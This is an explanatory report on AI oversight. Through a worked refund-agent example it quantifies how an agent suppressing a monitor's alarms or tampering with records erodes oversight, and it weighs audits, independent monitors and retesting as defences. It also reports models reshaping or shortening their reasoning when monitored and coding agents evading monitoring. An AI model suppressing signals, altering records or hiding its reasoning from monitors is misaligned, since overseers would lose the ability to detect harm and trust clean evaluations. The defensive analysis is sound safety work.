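Training can also make written reasoning easier or harder to monitor, and the direction is hard to predict. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that reinforcement learning can make reasoning more monitorable, but that this depends strongly on the training data. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than its predecessor's, and Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's finding that telling the model about a monitor can make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

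### How much damage an overseer can absorb

The 10,000-refund example shows how much a signal can weaken before the retailer should stop acting on it. The account monitor starts with a true-positive rate of 70% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and blocking requires a likelihood ratio of at least 4.95.

If something suppresses a share s of the true alarms, the likelihood ratio of an alarm falls to

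0.70 × (1 − s)/0.05 = 14(1 − s).

The ratio stays above 4.95 until s reaches about 65%. If the true alarms are intact but the false-positive rate rises to f, the ratio is 0.70/f, which stays above 4.95 until f reaches about 14%. So alarms are still worth acting on after a lot of damage.

| | Alarms | Alarms that are right | Chance of harm after silence | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact monitor | 565 | 12.4% | 0.32% | $5,475 |
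| Half of true alarms suppressed | 530 | 6.6% | 0.69% | $8,975 |
| False-positive rate of 14% | 1,456 | 4.8% | 0.35% | $9,930 |
| No monitor | – | – | – | $10,000 |

The retailer would notice the flood at once, because the number of alarms more than doubles. Suppression is much harder to notice, because losing half of the true alarms lowers the total only from 565 to 530, and chance alone often moves it by 20 or 30 between batches.

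An overseer who noticed the fall could easily mistake it for the agent becoming more careful. The agent still attempts wrong refunds at the same base rate of 1%, and the retailer now sends 65 of them per batch instead of 30. But the earlier formula, which estimates the base rate from the number of alarms, would put it at 0.46%, less than half the true rate.

### When silence is false reassurance

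With half of the true alarms suppressed, a refund that raises no alarm has a 0.69% chance of being wrong, but the overseer still believes the chance is 0.32%. For ordinary refunds, this mistake doesn't change any decision, because the retailer would have allowed them without a monitor. Losing those alarms removes most of the monitor's benefit, but the retailer is still slightly better off than with no monitor.

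The damage is worse when the overseer has relaxed another safeguard because the monitor raised no alarm. The retailer expected to cut its loss on the 10,000 refunds to customers with similar names from $45,000 to $32,250 by releasing the refunds the monitor didn't flag. If half of the true alarms are missing, it releases 650 of the 1,000 wrong refunds instead of 300 and loses $67,250. That is $22,250 more than it would have lost if it had no monitor and kept blocking all of them.

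Releasing refunds because the monitor is silent stops being worthwhile once suppression removes about 18% of the true alarms, compared with 65% for acting on alarms. An overseer should therefore require stronger evidence that a monitor is intact before removing a safeguard because it is silent than before acting on its alarms.

Developers face the same problem when they give a model more freedom because of a clean evaluation. OpenAI has warned that evaluations could overestimate how safe models are if the models learn to reshape their reasoning when they detect monitoring.

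### Keeping signals out of training

If no reward depends on what a model writes in its reasoning, training doesn't directly encourage the model to clean it up. The developer does forgo some improvement in behaviour, since OpenAI's penalised agent cheated less and solved more tasks honestly. Unfiltered reasoning may also be unfit to show to users, so OpenAI suggests having a separate model summarise it for them and keeping the original for monitoring.

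Keeping signals out of training is also hard. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected three Claude models and went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI found similar accidents of its own only after it built a system to search past training runs for them.

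Even a perfect separation wouldn't remove all the pressure. In its review of OpenAI's accident, Redwood notes that rewarding a model's final outputs can also change its reasoning, and that a model trained on an earlier model's outputs may inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. The reviewer thinks these effects could matter more than the accident did.

### Random audits

The retailer can detect suppression by checking a random sample of the refunds that raised no alarm. In a sample of 3,000, it should expect to find about 10 wrong refunds if the account monitor is intact, and about 21 if half of the monitor's true alarms are missing. That difference would usually be clear. In a sample of 300, the expected numbers are about one and two, so the check would provide almost no evidence either way.

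At $1.50 per check, auditing 3,000 refunds costs $4,500, nearly all of the $4,525 that the monitor saves per batch. The retailer could instead audit 300 refunds in each of ten batches, for $450 a batch. But if the suppression began with the first batch, the retailer would lose $3,500 per batch, or $35,000 by the end of the audit. Audits are easier to justify when a missed harm is expensive, and when they also deter an agent or a person from sending misleading signals.

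The auditor also has to find out what happened. If the agent has altered the order record, an auditor who consults that record will repeat the monitor's mistake. Asking the customer or the bank avoids this but takes longer. Some untrusted cases may be too complicated for the auditor to judge at all, and the problem Roger and colleagues describe arises in these cases.

### Independent channels

A second monitor limits the damage if whatever weakens the first can't affect it. Suppose the retailer uses the earlier pair of monitors with independent errors and blocks a refund when either raises an alarm. With both intact, this costs $251 more than using the account monitor alone. If half of the account monitor's true alarms disappear, the loss rises to $6,776 with both monitors, compared with $8,975 with the account monitor alone, a saving of about $2,200. Before running costs, the second monitor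 is worth having if the chance of such suppression is above roughly 10%.

Adding more detectors of the same kind doesn't provide this protection. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that several probes on one model's activations were only slightly better than a single probe. The three measurements in the tampering example are no better than one if the agent can write to all of them.

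Shkolnikov's design guards against planted content by making decisions independently of the language model. Ordinary software decides which operation to run and whether to act, using only trusted inputs. Shkolnikov proves that untrusted text can't change those decisions, though it can still influence what the model writes. Additional measures against that influence raised the share of attacks resisted from 27% to 94% in one test, and the share was still 87% when attackers adapted. The measures reduced the quality of answers to ordinary requests by about 4%. The guarantee also doesn't cover every decision a retailer needs to make, because some refunds depend on what the customer writes.

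Extra monitoring uses computing power as well. OpenAI says that monitoring all of Astra's tool use by outside customers has a "significant compute cost".

### Checking again after each model change

A developer can check whether an old monitor still works by testing it on cases with known answers. The retailer could prepare 30 refunds it knows are wrong. An intact account monitor should flag about 21 of them, and one that has lost half of its true alarms should flag 10 or 11. This takes far less work than auditing 3,000 real refunds, but it works only if the prepared cases resemble real ones and the agent doesn't treat them differently.

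In December 2025, OpenAI introduced 13 evaluations to track how monitorable models' written reasoning remains as the models change. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets and the code for the score, so other developers can repeat the measurements. But the score can stay steady even if a model stops mentioning one harmful goal, as in Redwood's example. A developer who worries about a particular kind of statement therefore needs a test for that kind.

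If a probe fails the test, refitting may repair it, as it did for probes of harmfulness and dishonesty. Refitting needs fresh labels if the old examples no longer resemble what the agent does. It can't help if the agent has altered the measurements that the labels come from, because the new probe will learn the same error.

A monitor that passes its tests must also be connected to the workloads it is meant to watch. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), OpenAI plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of workload and to automatically shut down any workload that falls short. This will stop some harmless work, but it will also stop work whose monitor is missing, which overseers could previously mistake for work whose monitor had raised no alarms.
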